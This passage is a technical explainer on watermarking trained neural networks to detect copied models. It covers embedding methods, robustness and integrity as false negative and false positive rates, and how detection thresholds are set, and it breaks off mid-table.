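# Robustness and integrity of model watermarks: false negatives, false positives and what they cost

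## How a model watermark is embedded, read and checked

A model watermark is a hidden signal that the owner of a trained neural network builds into it to recognise copies later. Reading the signal requires a watermark key, which the owner keeps secret. Photographs, recordings and films carried watermarks long before neural networks did. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, describe their work as the first attempt to put one into a deep neural network.

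A watermark can provide evidence that a model was copied, but it does not prevent copying. The watermark test can miss a stolen copy or flag a model that somebody else trained honestly.

### The copying problem

A neural network consists of a design and a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers and accounts for most of the cost, which goes on data, computing time and specialists. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-4 reportedly cost more than 100 million US dollars (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*). Copying a model is cheap by comparison, because whoever obtains the file of weights has the whole model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes how an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to the sharing site Hugging Face in January 2024.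 It turned out to be an internal model of the company Mistral, leaked by an employee of a business partner. In another case the paper describes from that year, the makers of the model Llama3-V withdrew it after admitting that they had derived it from somebody else's openly released model without attribution.

A model can also be copied without access to its file. In model extraction, the copier sends inputs to the owner's service, records the answers, and trains a new model on the pairs. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that a campaign of this kind had produced over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*, 2026). OpenAI made a similar accusation against the Chinese company Moonshot that September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Both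 are allegations by competitors. Extraction is hard to prevent, however, because a commercial service has to return answers to its customers. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) concludes that preventing theft entirely may be impossible. Owners therefore need a way to recognise a copy running behind someone else's service.

In a simple example, an owner trains a classifier to sort photographs into ten classes, such as automobile, ship and frog. During training, the owner also teaches it to give unusual answers to 100 secret pictures. This watermarked network is the source model. One rival steals the weights and trains them a little further on new photographs. Another queries the owner's service and trains a new network on the answers. Each rival now has a surrogate model, which is a model derived from the source model in either of these ways. A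 third company trains its own ten-class classifier on photographs it collected itself, without using the source model. Its network is a reference model, which papers also call an "independent" or "unmarked" model. All of these classifiers may be about equally accurate on ordinary photographs. The owner's test should flag the surrogates but not the reference model.

### Three procedures

*SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) compares watermarking schemes for image classifiers and describes them all with the same few procedures. Here, $K$ is the watermark key and $m$ is a message of $N$ bits.

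- Embed($K$, $m$, model) returns a marked model that carries the message.
- Extract($K$, suspect model) returns a message $\hat m$, whatever the suspect is. Any network yields some string of bits.
- Verify compares $\hat m$ with $m$ and answers yes or no.

The comparison uses the watermark accuracy, the share of positions at which the two messages agree:

$$\text{watermark accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of positions } i \text{ with } \hat m_i = m_i}{N}$$

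Verify returns yes, meaning that the suspect model derives from the owner's, when the watermark accuracy reaches a decision threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 1. In the running example, if $\theta$ is 0.5, a suspect that gives the taught answer to 62 of the 100 secret pictures counts as derived, and one that gives it to 9 does not.

The same watermark accuracy can mean different things in different schemes. A network trained without the key will match about half the bits of a binary message by chance, but only about a tenth of a list of random labels drawn from ten classes. An accuracy of 0.5 is therefore what chance would produce for the binary message but well above chance for the labels, so the threshold has to account for the accuracy of unrelated models.

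### Bits in the weights

Large networks have far more parameters than their task requires, so many different settings of the weights perform about equally well. In *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, Li, Wang and Barni (2021) identify this redundancy as what makes it possible to embed a watermark. The scheme of Uchida and colleagues uses this redundancy directly, by steering training towards weights that also encode a message.

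The owner first picks one convolutional layer. Such a layer consists of filters, small blocks of weights that the network slides across an image to detect local patterns. In the main experiment, the layer had 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 64 weights each. The owner then averages the filters position by position to get a single list $w$ of 576 numbers. The average doesn't depend on the order of the filters, which matters because anyone can shuffle them without changing what the network computes, provided they rearrange the next layer to match.

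The key is a matrix $X$ of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, with one row for each bit of the message and one column for each entry of $w$. To read bit $j$, the owner multiplies each entry of $w$ by the corresponding entry of row $j$, adds up the products, and looks at the sign:

$$\hat b_j = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i X_{ji}\, w_i \ge 0, \quad \text{otherwise } \hat b_j = 0$$

Suppose there are three weights instead of 576, with $w = (0.2, -0.1, 0.4)$, and the row is $(-0.6, 1.2, 0.1)$. The sum is −0.12 − 0.12 + 0.04 = −0.20, so the bit is 0, but the three weights look ordinary to someone without $X$.

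If the owner wants that bit to read 1, the weights have to move, and they move during training. Training normally lowers a loss $E_0$, a number that measures the network's mistakes on its task. Uchida and colleagues add a second term, so that the total is $E_0 + \lambda E_R$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the watermark counts and

$$E_R = -\sum_j \big(b_j \log y_j + (1-b_j)\log(1-y_j)\big), \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i X_{ji} w_i}}$$

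Here $b_j$ is the bit the owner wants and $y_j$ is a smoothed version of the bit the weights currently give. The term is large when they disagree. Its slope with respect to weight $w_i$ is $\sum_j (y_j - b_j) X_{ji}$, so each training step moves $w$ along the rows whose bits still read wrong. In the toy case $y$ is about 0.45. A step of size 0.25 adds 0.25 × 0.55 times the row to $w$ and raises the sum from −0.20 to about +0.05, so the bit now reads 1. In the real network, training adjusts the same weights for 256 such sums and the ordinary task at once.

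They turn out to be compatible. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits without a reading error, and the marked network misclassified 7.97% of test images against 8.04% for an unmarked one. Read with a random key, an unmarked network got 53.1% of the bits wrong, which is what guessing would give. (Their test message consisted entirely of ones. That looks like a special case, but a 0 read through one random row is the same thing as a 1 read through that row with its signs reversed, so it costs the result little.)

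In another of their trials, the key tied each bit to a single weight. The test error rose slightly, to 8.21%, and the distribution of the weights changed visibly, which might alert a thief to the watermark. The random key spreads each bit thinly over all the weights and leaves the distribution almost unchanged. In a further trial, they edited the weights of a finished network without regard to the task, and any edit strong enough to write every bit correctly raised the test error to at least 10.57%. Embedding therefore has to happen while the network is learning its task or during a further round of training.

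### Labels for a secret set of images

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, put the watermark in the network's behaviour. They adapted the backdoor, a known attack in which someone trains a network to give chosen wrong answers to a particular set of inputs while behaving normally on everything else. An owner can train their own network this way and keep the inputs secret. The inputs and their taught answers form a trigger set, which serves as the watermark key.

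Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images, called trigger images, and assigned each a random class, such as "automobile". They then trained the classifier on its normal photographs, adding two trigger images to every batch of 100. The method works both when training a network from scratch and when further training a finished one. To check a suspect model, the owner submits the 100 trigger images and counts how many of the assigned labels it returns. This scheme is the running example.

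The random draws matter. An abstract image has no correct class, so a reference model has no reason to agree with the owner's label more often than luck allows. Nor does the disclosure of some trigger images help anyone to guess the rest. Adi and colleagues measured ordinary test accuracy and trigger responses on three collections of photographs, here with the triggers present from the start of training:

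| Data set | Classes | Test accuracy, unmarked | Test accuracy, marked | Taught labels returned, unmarked | Taught labels returned, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | 7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 66.64% | 66.51% | 0% | 100% |

The gap between marked and unmarked networks is as wide as it could be, and the loss in accuracy is within a few tenths of a point. The figures for unmarked networks are weak evidence, though, because there is only one for each data set, and a single 7% isn't enough to estimate how much reference models vary.

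In the formal version of the scheme, the owner runs three algorithms, KeyGen, Mark and Verify. Mark corresponds to Embed, and Verify handles both extraction and comparison. KeyGen draws the trigger set and, unlike the bare procedures, also produces a cryptographic commitment to every image and label. The commitment hides the content until the owner opens it and prevents the owner from changing it later. The owner publishes the commitments with a time stamp before any dispute and opens them in front of a judge, who can then confirm that the owner did not make up the trigger set after seeing the suspect model. The judge has to be trustworthy, because anyone who learns the trigger set can retrain a stolen copy on it and remove the mark.

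### What access the check needs, and what it can reveal

Uchida and colleagues' check is white-box, meaning it requires the suspect model's parameters, while Adi and colleagues' check is black-box and needs only the model's answers to queries. Boenisch regards black-box access as the more realistic assumption, and it is the only kind available in the running example, because the rivals sell predictions and keep their weights private. A white-box check becomes possible if a suspect publishes its weights or a court orders their disclosure. The distinction depends on the access a check needs rather than strictly on where the signal sits. For example, DeepSigns, a scheme in Lukas and colleagues' comparison, uses trigger inputs as Adi and colleagues' scheme does, but it needs white-box access because it reads its bits from the activity inside a hidden layer while the network processes those images.

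Watermarks also differ in how much information they carry. A multi-bit watermark carries a message chosen by the owner, who can put a different message in each customer's copy so that a leaked copy identifies the customer it came from. A zero-bit watermark shows only that it is present. Li and colleagues explain the name by noting that a detector for $N$-bit messages has $2^N + 1$ possible results, one for each message and one for "no watermark", so only two remain when $N = 0$. Trigger sets can be either kind, depending on how they are used. Boenisch gives random trigger inputs as an example of a zero-bit watermark, while Lukas and colleagues list Adi and colleagues' scheme as multi-bit. If the labels are drawn at random, a match shows only that the model is the owner's, but if the owner derives them from a message, 100 labels from ten classes can carry about 332 bits.

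### Fingerprints and marks in generated content

A fingerprint is an identifying behaviour that the owner finds in a model rather than embeds in it. The owner of the ten-class classifier could search for photographs that the source model misclassifies in some unusual way, then check whether a suspect model makes the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues distinguish watermarks from fingerprints by how they are checked. A watermark check uses a secret key to look for a signal, whereas a fingerprint check measures how similar two models are. Fingerprinting does not affect the model's accuracy, and it works for models already in circulation. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that it is too late to watermark those models. However, two models can also be similar for innocent reasons, such as overlapping training data.

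The literature on language models does not keep to this usage. Most watermarks for these models follow Adi and colleagues' pattern, but replace images and labels with secret prompts and replies the model is trained to give. Many of the papers that introduce these watermarks call them "fingerprints". Xu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" as the general term and call embedded marks "invasive" fingerprints.

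Watermarks in generated content are meant to show whether a text or picture came from a given model, so every output has to carry them. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) notes that a model watermark only has to appear when the verifier prompts for it. The two kinds overlap when a model trained on watermarked text reproduces the signal in its own output.

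## Robustness and integrity defined as two error rates

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of surrogate models that the owner's test misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of reference models that it flags. A watermark is robust if its FNR is low and has integrity if its FPR is low. Researchers took some years to adopt these two terms and still don't use them consistently.

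### The requirement lists

Uchida and colleagues adapted five requirements from image watermarking: fidelity, robustness, capacity, security and efficiency. Fidelity meant that the watermark should not harm the network's performance, and robustness meant that it should survive fine-tuning (further training, often on new data) and compression. None of the requirements addressed whether a test would correctly classify models without a watermark.

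A year later, Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepSigns*, added reliability, meaning few false negatives when the owner checks with the right key, and integrity, meaning few false positives. They objected that earlier black-box schemes detected marked models well but had not dealt with false positives. They also added generalizability, meaning that a scheme works with both white-box and black-box access.

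Their list separates reliability, which concerns the marked model as the owner released it, from robustness, which concerns the same model after somebody has modified it. A failure of either leaves a copy unrecognised. Boenisch keeps both. Lukas and colleagues drop reliability and define robustness as the survival of the watermark in surrogate models. This loses little, because an unmodified copy is the easiest surrogate to recognise. They also require, for integrity, that models trained without access to the source model do not retain the watermark.

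The term "reliability" causes the most confusion. In *DeepSigns*, it concerns missed copies, which are false negatives. *DAWN* (2019), which describes a scheme that falsifies a small share of a service's answers, uses it to mean that a positive verdict can be trusted, so there it concerns false positives. *TATTOOED* (2022) defines it as a positive verdict if and only if the model contains the watermark, which covers both errors, but also lists integrity. Xu and colleagues use it to mean that unrelated models don't produce a positive verdict. They add that work on traditional watermarking often calls this property "fidelity", a word that Uchida, Rouhani and Boenisch all use to mean that the watermark doesn't harm the model's performance.

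Other papers cover the false positive rate under "uniqueness", as *DeepTracer* (2025) does, or include the ability to tell copies from independently trained models in "effectiveness", as *WGLE* (2025) does. In *DeepiSign-G* (2024), "integrity" refers to detecting unauthorised changes to a model, which is a different task from recognising a copy despite them. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) and *SEW* (2026) still include integrity in the false-alarm sense among their requirements.

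### Two conditions on extracted messages

Lukas and colleagues also state robustness and integrity formally. Let $\hat M$ be the source model, which Embed produced from an unmarked model $M$, and let $E(K, X)$ be the message that Extract reads from a model $X$ with the key $K$. The function $\Delta(a, b)$ gives the share of positions at which two messages agree. Robustness requires that, for any removal attack $\mathcal A$,

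$$\Delta\big(E(K,\hat M),\; E(K,\mathcal A(\hat M))\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

and integrity requires that, for an unmarked model $M_0$ trained independently,

$$\Delta\big(E(K,\hat M),\; E(K,M_0)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

A removal attack is any procedure that starts from the source model and returns a surrogate, so $\mathcal A(\hat M)$ is the thief's model. The number $\varepsilon \ge 0$ is a tolerance. With the 100 secret pictures of the running example and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a surrogate must agree with the source model on at least 90 pictures, and a reference model may agree on at most 10. The owner can still miss the second requirement, because a reference model that matches each label with probability one tenth will exceed 10 matches about 42% of the time.

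Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. For example, if Extract ignores the model and always returns a string of ones, its output is the same for the source model and every surrogate, whatever the thief does. Lukas and colleagues note that this makes their robustness condition trivial to satisfy for zero-bit watermarks, where a string of ones is the result the owner hopes for. The corresponding Verify always returns yes, so it has no false negatives, but as Boenisch points out, it would also lead the owner to accuse honest parties of theft.

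A Verify that always returns "no" has no false positives but misses every theft. Comparing checksums has nearly the same defect. The owner computes a checksum of the weight file, a short string that changes whenever the file does, and checks whether the suspect's file has the same one. No honest developer will reproduce it by accident, but a thief can evade the test by changing one weight in its last decimal place.

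With binary messages, a reference model matches about half the bits by chance, so the integrity condition needs an $\varepsilon$ somewhat above 0.5 for honest models to pass reliably. If the robustness condition uses the same $\varepsilon$, surrogates need to match only slightly less than half the bits, which an honest network does by luck. Requiring very low agreement from honest models would also be a mistake. A model that matched none of 256 bits would be extremely suspicious, because chance produces that result with probability $2^{-256}$, whereas reversing the sign of every weight in a marked layer produces it immediately.

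The usable version replaces the tolerance with the decision threshold $\theta$, which should lie above the watermark accuracy that reference models reach and below what surrogates retain:

$$\text{FNR} = \Pr[\text{accuracy of a surrogate} < \theta], \qquad \text{FPR} = \Pr[\text{accuracy of a reference model} \ge \theta]$$

Lukas and colleagues do this in their experiments, with a separate threshold for each scheme and data set, from below 0.01 to above 0.8.

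### The security game

Cryptographers often define security through a game that sets what an attacker may do and what counts as winning. Lukas and colleagues combine their two requirements in such a game, where the owner must tell a surrogate model from a reference model.

1. Training produces two accurate, unmarked models, $M$ and $M_0$. The owner receives $M$.
2. The owner embeds the watermark in $M$, which gives the source model $\hat M$.
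3. The attacker derives a surrogate $M_1$ from $\hat M$.
4. A fair coin $b$ selects $M_0$ or $M_1$, and the owner receives the selected model without learning which it is.
5. The owner runs Verify, which should return 1 for the surrogate and 0 for the reference model. The attacker wins if $\Pr[\text{Verify}(K, M_b) = b] \le 0.5 + \varepsilon$.

The probability in the last step depends only on the two error rates. Half the time the coin selects the surrogate, and the verdict is right with probability $1 - \text{FNR}$. The rest of the time it selects the reference model, and the verdict is right with probability $1 - \text{FPR}$. Therefore

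$$\Pr[\text{right verdict}] = \tfrac12(1-\text{FNR}) + \tfrac12(1-\text{FPR}) = 1 - \frac{\text{FNR}+\text{FPR}}{2}$$

Requiring this to be at most $0.5 + \varepsilon$ and rearranging gives the attacker's winning condition:

$$\text{FNR} + \text{FPR} \ge 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

The game disposes of the trivial tests, since always answering yes and always answering no both produce errors that sum to 1. It is much less demanding about everything else. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the attacker needs a sum of at least 0.98:

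| Test | FNR | FPR | Probability of a right verdict | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | attacker |
| Always answers no | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | attacker |
| Misses nine thefts in ten, never accuses wrongly | 0.9 | 0 | 0.55 | owner |
| Catches every theft, flags nine honest models in ten | 0 | 0.9 | 0.55 | owner |
| Errs one time in twenty on either kind of model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | owner |

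So a watermark that lets 90% of thieves escape still passes, and so does one that would accuse most honest developers. The standard is this weak because the owner does the guessing. In a typical cryptographic game the attacker guesses, and a small $\varepsilon$ is strict because it keeps the attacker's success rate close to chance. Here, a small $\varepsilon$ only requires the owner to do slightly better than chance. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.45 would be much stricter, since the owner would have to be right more than 95% of the time, but the sum would still not show how the errors divide between missed thefts and false accusations.

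The fair coin also matters. Suppose an owner uses the test in the last row of the table to check 1,000 classifiers, ten of which are stolen. On average, the test catches 9.5 of the stolen models and flags 49.5 honest ones, so more than four in five accusations are false.

Papers usually don't report their results as the sum of the two error rates. *LineageMark* (2026), on a watermark for tracing contributions through chains of derived models, gives both rates at one threshold. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), on a fingerprint for language models, gives an equal error rate of 7.3%, which is the error at the threshold where the two rates are equal. That would mean a correct verdict 92.7% of the time in the game. *OpenStamp* (2026), on a watermark for openly released language models, reports detection at a fixed false positive rate of 1%. This format seems the most useful for an owner who might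 end up in court, because it sets the risk of a false accusation before the test's detection rate is measured. Lukas and colleagues similarly choose thresholds that an unmarked model should reach with a probability of about 5%, then try to push surrogates below them.

### The quality clause

A thief can always destroy a watermark by replacing every weight with a random number, but the resulting model is useless. Robustness therefore applies only to surrogates that stay accurate, and it requires that removing the watermark substantially reduce the model's quality.

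Each definition includes this clause in some form. *DAWN* requires that a thief cannot remove the watermark without making the model "unusable". Lukas and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the surrogate is also well trained. They measure its stealing loss, which is the source model's test accuracy minus the surrogate's, and allow up to five percentage points. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, write the limit into their game. Their attacker receives a watermarked version of some original $x$, returns $x'$, and wins if $x'$ is unmarked and

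$$L(x, x') \le \ell$$

where $L$ measures the loss of quality and $\ell$ is the largest loss that still counts as acceptable.

Whether a scheme counts as robust can depend on how much accuracy loss the definition allows an attacker. Lukas and colleagues attacked eleven schemes, and on CIFAR-10 removing any scheme's watermark lowered accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, removal lowered accuracy by three points for a scheme they call Jia, after its first author, and by at most two for the others. They set the limit at five points, so no scheme counted as robust on either data set. With a limit of 2.5 points, Jia would have counted as robust on ImageNet, at least against the attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, no scheme would have counted as robust even with a limit of one point.

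A five-point drop in accuracy is also more serious on some tasks than on others. The CIFAR-10 source models classified 94.2% of test images correctly, so a surrogate at the five-point limit makes nearly twice as many errors as the original. On ImageNet, where the source models reached 75.5%, the same drop adds only about a fifth to the errors. Average accuracy can also hide damage. Lukas and colleagues observe that a network that forgets one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes loses only about 0.1 points of accuracy. A surrogate could therefore forget dozens of classes and still count as well trained. Language models have no single accuracy figure. Christ and colleagues instead use the distance between lists of parameters in their proofs and scores from another language model in their experiments.

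The clause also excludes some apparent successes. Rouhani and colleagues fine-tuned a marked CIFAR-10 network until its accuracy fell from about 81% to 60%, and they could still read every bit of the watermark. This is a good sign for the scheme, but few thieves would want the model, and a five-point limit on accuracy loss excludes it from the surrogates that robustness covers.

A limit on quality loss is still not enough, because a thief with plenty of data and computing power could discard the source model and train an accurate, unmarked one from scratch. Apart from the thief's motive, the new model would be no different from a reference model, so integrity requires that the test not flag it. Robustness against a thief with unlimited resources therefore contradicts integrity, and any workable definition has to restrict the thief's resources or knowledge. Lukas and colleagues leave computing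 power unlimited but allow the thief labels for at most a third of the data. Christ and colleagues assume that the thief is uncertain about what high-quality text looks like.

### Rates over a population of models

Testing one suspect model gives a single verdict, but an error rate has to be defined over many possible cases. Two networks with the same design and training data will differ if training starts from different random weights, and one may match nine taught labels while the other matches fourteen. The owner's key is also random. An error rate is therefore a probability over the keys the owner might have drawn and the models other people might have made.

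Robustness has to hold against the worst attack, because a thief chooses which attack to use. If one attack in ten always removes the watermark and the other nine never do, the average false negative rate is 10%, but a thief who knows which attack works will always escape detection. Averaging the false negative rate makes sense only over keys and the random elements of training. For the false positive rate, an average over honest developers is reasonable because they are not trying to trigger the test.

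A high detection rate on ordinary derivatives is therefore only partial evidence of robustness. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a fingerprint based on how models refuse requests, which matched all 76 derived models to the correct family out of six. The derivatives were made using four common kinds of modification, including merging models and storing weights at lower precision. The result shows how well the method recognises ordinary reuse, but a thief who deliberately tried to evade it might succeed.

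A false positive rate can be averaged over keys or over models. Christ and colleagues average over keys. They call a watermark sound if, for any fixed model, the test has only a negligible probability of detecting the watermark with a freshly drawn key. This covers every model, however it was trained, provided that the key was drawn independently of that model. The definition works for their scheme because the key is random noise. Where the owner computes the key from the source model, other networks may react to it in similar ways, and measuring how often this happens requires a sample of reference models. Lukas and colleagues varied both keys and models, testing 100 keys per scheme on 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet.

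Frontier Stitching, one of the schemes they tested, uses photographs slightly altered to make a network misclassify them, and the owner trains the source model to classify them correctly. Other developers harden their networks against such alterations for security reasons, and a hardened network can pass the ownership test without any contact with the source model. The false positive rate therefore depends on how many hardened networks the sample contains.

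*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using comparison models that resemble the suspect model. If the suspect writes Python code and works in French, the best comparisons are other French models for Python code. Models with the same purpose tend to give the same answers even when neither was copied from the other, and this agreement would look like copying if the comparison models were general English chatbots.

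*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) calls models independent if their training began from separate random weights. This definition allows an exact calculation, under assumptions about how training works, from simulated copies of the two models rather than a sample of reference models. But it would also count a network trained from scratch on the answers of the owner's service as independent, although that network is a surrogate. If two companies each fine-tuned the same public model, the results would not count as independent, although neither company had used the other's work.

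*LineageMark* draws its negative cases from another population, 50 invalid keys each tried on four models, to measure how easily someone with a wrong key could claim a contribution. Its scheme accepted one of the 200 false claims, while a rival scheme accepted 176. These figures are relevant to disputes between claimants, but they don't measure how often a correct key flags an honest company's model.

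Samples of reference models also tend to be small. Rouhani and colleagues tested integrity on six unmarked networks, three with the source model's design and three with other designs, and found no false positives. When none of $n$ independent trials produces an error, the upper limit on the true error rate at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For six networks that limit is 39%, so the count alone establishes very little. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* used eight independently trained models, which gives a limit of 31%, but the similarities it found between them were so close to zero that the real risk is probably much lower.

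Repeating the test on the same few models does not solve the problem. *SHield* (2026), on a watermark for digital models of moving three-dimensional scenes, reports 20 checks on each of 80 models. All 1,600 checks should have come back negative, and all did. If the checks were independent, this would put the false positive rate below 0.19%, but checks on the same model tend to succeed or fail together. Counting models instead gives a limit of 3.68% on the chance that a model produces any false positive. The 80 models came from only 16 scenes, and counting scenes gives a limit of 17.07% on the chance that a scene produces any.

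## Setting the decision threshold

Choosing a decision threshold also sets the false positive rate, which is the share of reference models whose watermark accuracy reaches the threshold. If the owner drew the trigger labels at random, they can work out this rate with a short calculation. For most other watermarks, the owner has to estimate it from a sample of reference models, which is usually too small to show that the rate is very low.

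### Matches by luck

Suppose the owner in the running example drew each of the 100 labels independently and uniformly at random from the ten classes. Then the owner's label for a picture matches a reference model's answer with probability 1/10, whatever that answer is.

For $n$ pictures and $K$ classes, the probability of agreeing on $k$ particular pictures and disagreeing on the rest is $(1/K)^k(1-1/K)^{n-k}$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose those $k$ pictures. Adding up every count from $m$ to $n$ gives the probability of at least $m$ matches, which statisticians call a binomial tail:

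$$\Pr[\text{at least } m \text{ matches}] = \sum_{k=m}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{n-k}$$

With only three pictures and ten classes, for example, two or more matches have probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

With 100 pictures and ten classes, a reference model matches ten labels on average. It matches 15 or more with probability 7.3% and 16 or more with probability 4.0%, so 16 is the lowest threshold that keeps false positives under 5%. A limit of one in a million requires 28 matches. The second limit is 50,000 times stricter, but it raises the threshold by only 12 matches because the tail shrinks so quickly. The same calculation for 100 positions with other numbers of possible answers gives:

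| Possible answers | Matches needed for a rate under 5% | Actual rate | Matches needed for a rate under one in a million | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 4.4% | 74 | 0.83 in a million |
| 10 | 16 | 4.0% | 28 | 0.35 in a million |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.46% | 5 | 0.07 in a million |

Networks often assign strange pictures to some classes more than others. A classifier might classify most abstract images as "frog", for example. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, point out that this bias does not affect the formula. The randomness comes from the owner's labels, and each label has a one-in-ten probability of being "frog" however often the network gives that answer.

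Poursiami and colleagues also tested the formula on hyperdimensional classifiers. Such a classifier stores one very long list of numbers for each class and assigns an input to the class whose list it most resembles. They used 50 triggers with random labels and ran 36,000 checks on each of four data sets, always with a key unrelated to the model. With ten classes and a threshold of 11 matches, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.935%. They measured 0.925% on handwritten digits and 0.966% on pictures of clothing. At 14 matches, the formula gives 0.029%, or about ten false alarms in 36,000 checks. The measured rates were 0.014% and 0.042%, or about five and 15 false alarms, which is within ordinary chance variation.

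These checks varied the keys far more than the models, so they confirm the formula as an average over keys, but a real owner has only one key. If every honest network called all 100 abstract pictures "frog", a threshold of 16 would flag every honest network whenever the owner's key contained at least 16 "frog" labels, as about 4% of keys would. Real networks agree with each other less than that, but this risk is why an owner should test a new key on some reference models before using it. A threshold of 28 also helps, since only about one key in three million would contain that many "frog" labels.

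The formula can still give an upper limit on the false positive rate for language models, although they do not choose from a short list of classes. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several watermarks for language models. One of them, Chain & Hash, uses a cryptographic hash to assign each of ten secret questions one of 256 replies, and its owner needs two matches. If the hash behaves like a random draw, an unrelated model matches each reply with probability at most 1/256, so the false positive rate is at most 0.07%. The real rate should be far lower because most answers from an unrelated model will not be among the 256 replies.

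### Thresholds measured on reference models

None of the papers that Lukas and colleagues surveyed gave a method for choosing a threshold, so they estimated the thresholds themselves. For each scheme, they read 100 keys, each with 100 positions, on the reference models. They modelled the matches with a normal distribution and set the threshold at the accuracy that only 5% of the distribution exceeds.

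If every position matched by pure chance, this procedure would give a threshold of about

$$\frac{1}{K} + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)}$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations above the average that cuts off the top 5% of a normal curve. The last column below gives this value for the schemes where the owner's answers are random.

| Scheme | What counts as a match | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | By pure chance |
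|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | A random class for each picture | 0.1504 | 0.0066 | 0.149 and 0.006 |
| DAWN | A random class for each falsified answer | 0.1641 | 0.0061 | 0.149 and 0.006 |
| Uchida | Bits read from the weights | 0.5798 | 0.5817 | 0.582 |
| DeepSigns | Bits read from activity in a hidden layer | 0.5254 | 0.5848 | 0.582 |
| DeepMarks | Correlation with the owner's signature | 0.3964 | 0.3183 | – |
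| Unrelated | One class for all pictures from another domain | 0.1485 | 0.0074 | – |
| Content | One class for pictures with a white square | 0.0717 | 0.0018 | – |
| Noise | One class for pictures with added noise | 0.4867 | 0.0229 | – |
| Jia | One class for pictures of a similar class with a small square | 0.0518 | 0.1638 | – |
| Blackmarks | One of two groups of classes | 0.6225 | 0.8073 | – |
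| Frontier Stitching | The correct class for altered pictures | 0.5330 | 0.7164 | – |

For both Adi and colleagues' scheme and Uchida and colleagues' scheme, the measured thresholds agree closely with the calculated ones. An owner who uses either scheme can rely on the calculation and use reference models to check it.

Blackmarks divides the classes into two groups and alters a picture from one group until the source model assigns it to the other, so each position holds one bit. If reference models responded to these pictures like coin flips, the same arithmetic would give a threshold of about 0.58 on both data sets. But an alteration that fools one network often fools others too, so a reference model can give the owner's answer even if it has no connection to the source model. How often this happens depends on the networks and the pictures, and can't be calculated from the number of groups.

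In Frontier Stitching, half of the altered pictures fool the source model before embedding and half do not. The owner's label is always the correct class, which honest developers also train their models to predict. A reference model that classified the harmless half correctly and misclassified the rest would match 50 labels out of 100, and it would match more if some of the alterations failed to fool it. The 0.5330 measured on CIFAR-10 is only slightly above 0.50, while the 0.7164 on ImageNet suggests that many alterations did not fool other networks. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the chance formula would have given 0.006.

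The Unrelated scheme is close to the chance values for a different reason, since it assigns one class to all its pictures. The number of matches then depends on how often a network assigns unfamiliar pictures to that class, so testing 100 pictures may be almost equivalent to a single independent test. Noise also uses a single class, and its CIFAR-10 threshold is 0.4867.

The normal approximation is also inaccurate when matches are rare. The ImageNet threshold for Adi and colleagues' scheme, 0.0066, is less than one match in 100, so a single match is enough for a positive result. An unrelated network gets at least one match with probability 9.5%, almost twice the intended 5%. Even with ten classes, the approximation is inaccurate at strict limits. For a false-positive rate of one in a million, it gives a threshold of 25 matches, but the exact probability of 25 or more is 13 in a million.

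The 5% setting also made removal harder in Lukas and colleagues' tests, because a surrogate has to lose more of the watermark to fall below a low threshold. An owner who wanted one false positive in a million would need 28 matches on CIFAR-10, so a thief could escape by erasing fewer labels than in those tests.

*DeepTracer* measured how often unmarked classifiers for pictures of clothing match the taught labels under ten schemes. The rate was 12.62% for Adi and colleagues' scheme, not far from the 10% expected by chance, and 0.00% for *DeepTracer*'s own. The zero is hard to interpret because *DeepTracer* builds its final key only from pictures for which an unmarked model does not return the taught label, so testing the key on that same model must give zero. Estimating the false positive rate requires models that were not used to choose the key. *DeepTracer* also gives no value for the decision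 threshold, describing it only as predefined.

### Calibrating on reference models, on surrogates or midway

A threshold can also take account of surrogates. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe three ways for a judge to set one. The judge can use the highest accuracy among several reference models, the lowest accuracy among several surrogates, or the average of reference models and surrogates. They tested all three, counting a suspect as stolen if its accuracy was above the threshold. Some of the resulting thresholds, in per cent and averaged over five runs, were:

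| Scheme and data | From reference models | Midway | From surrogates |
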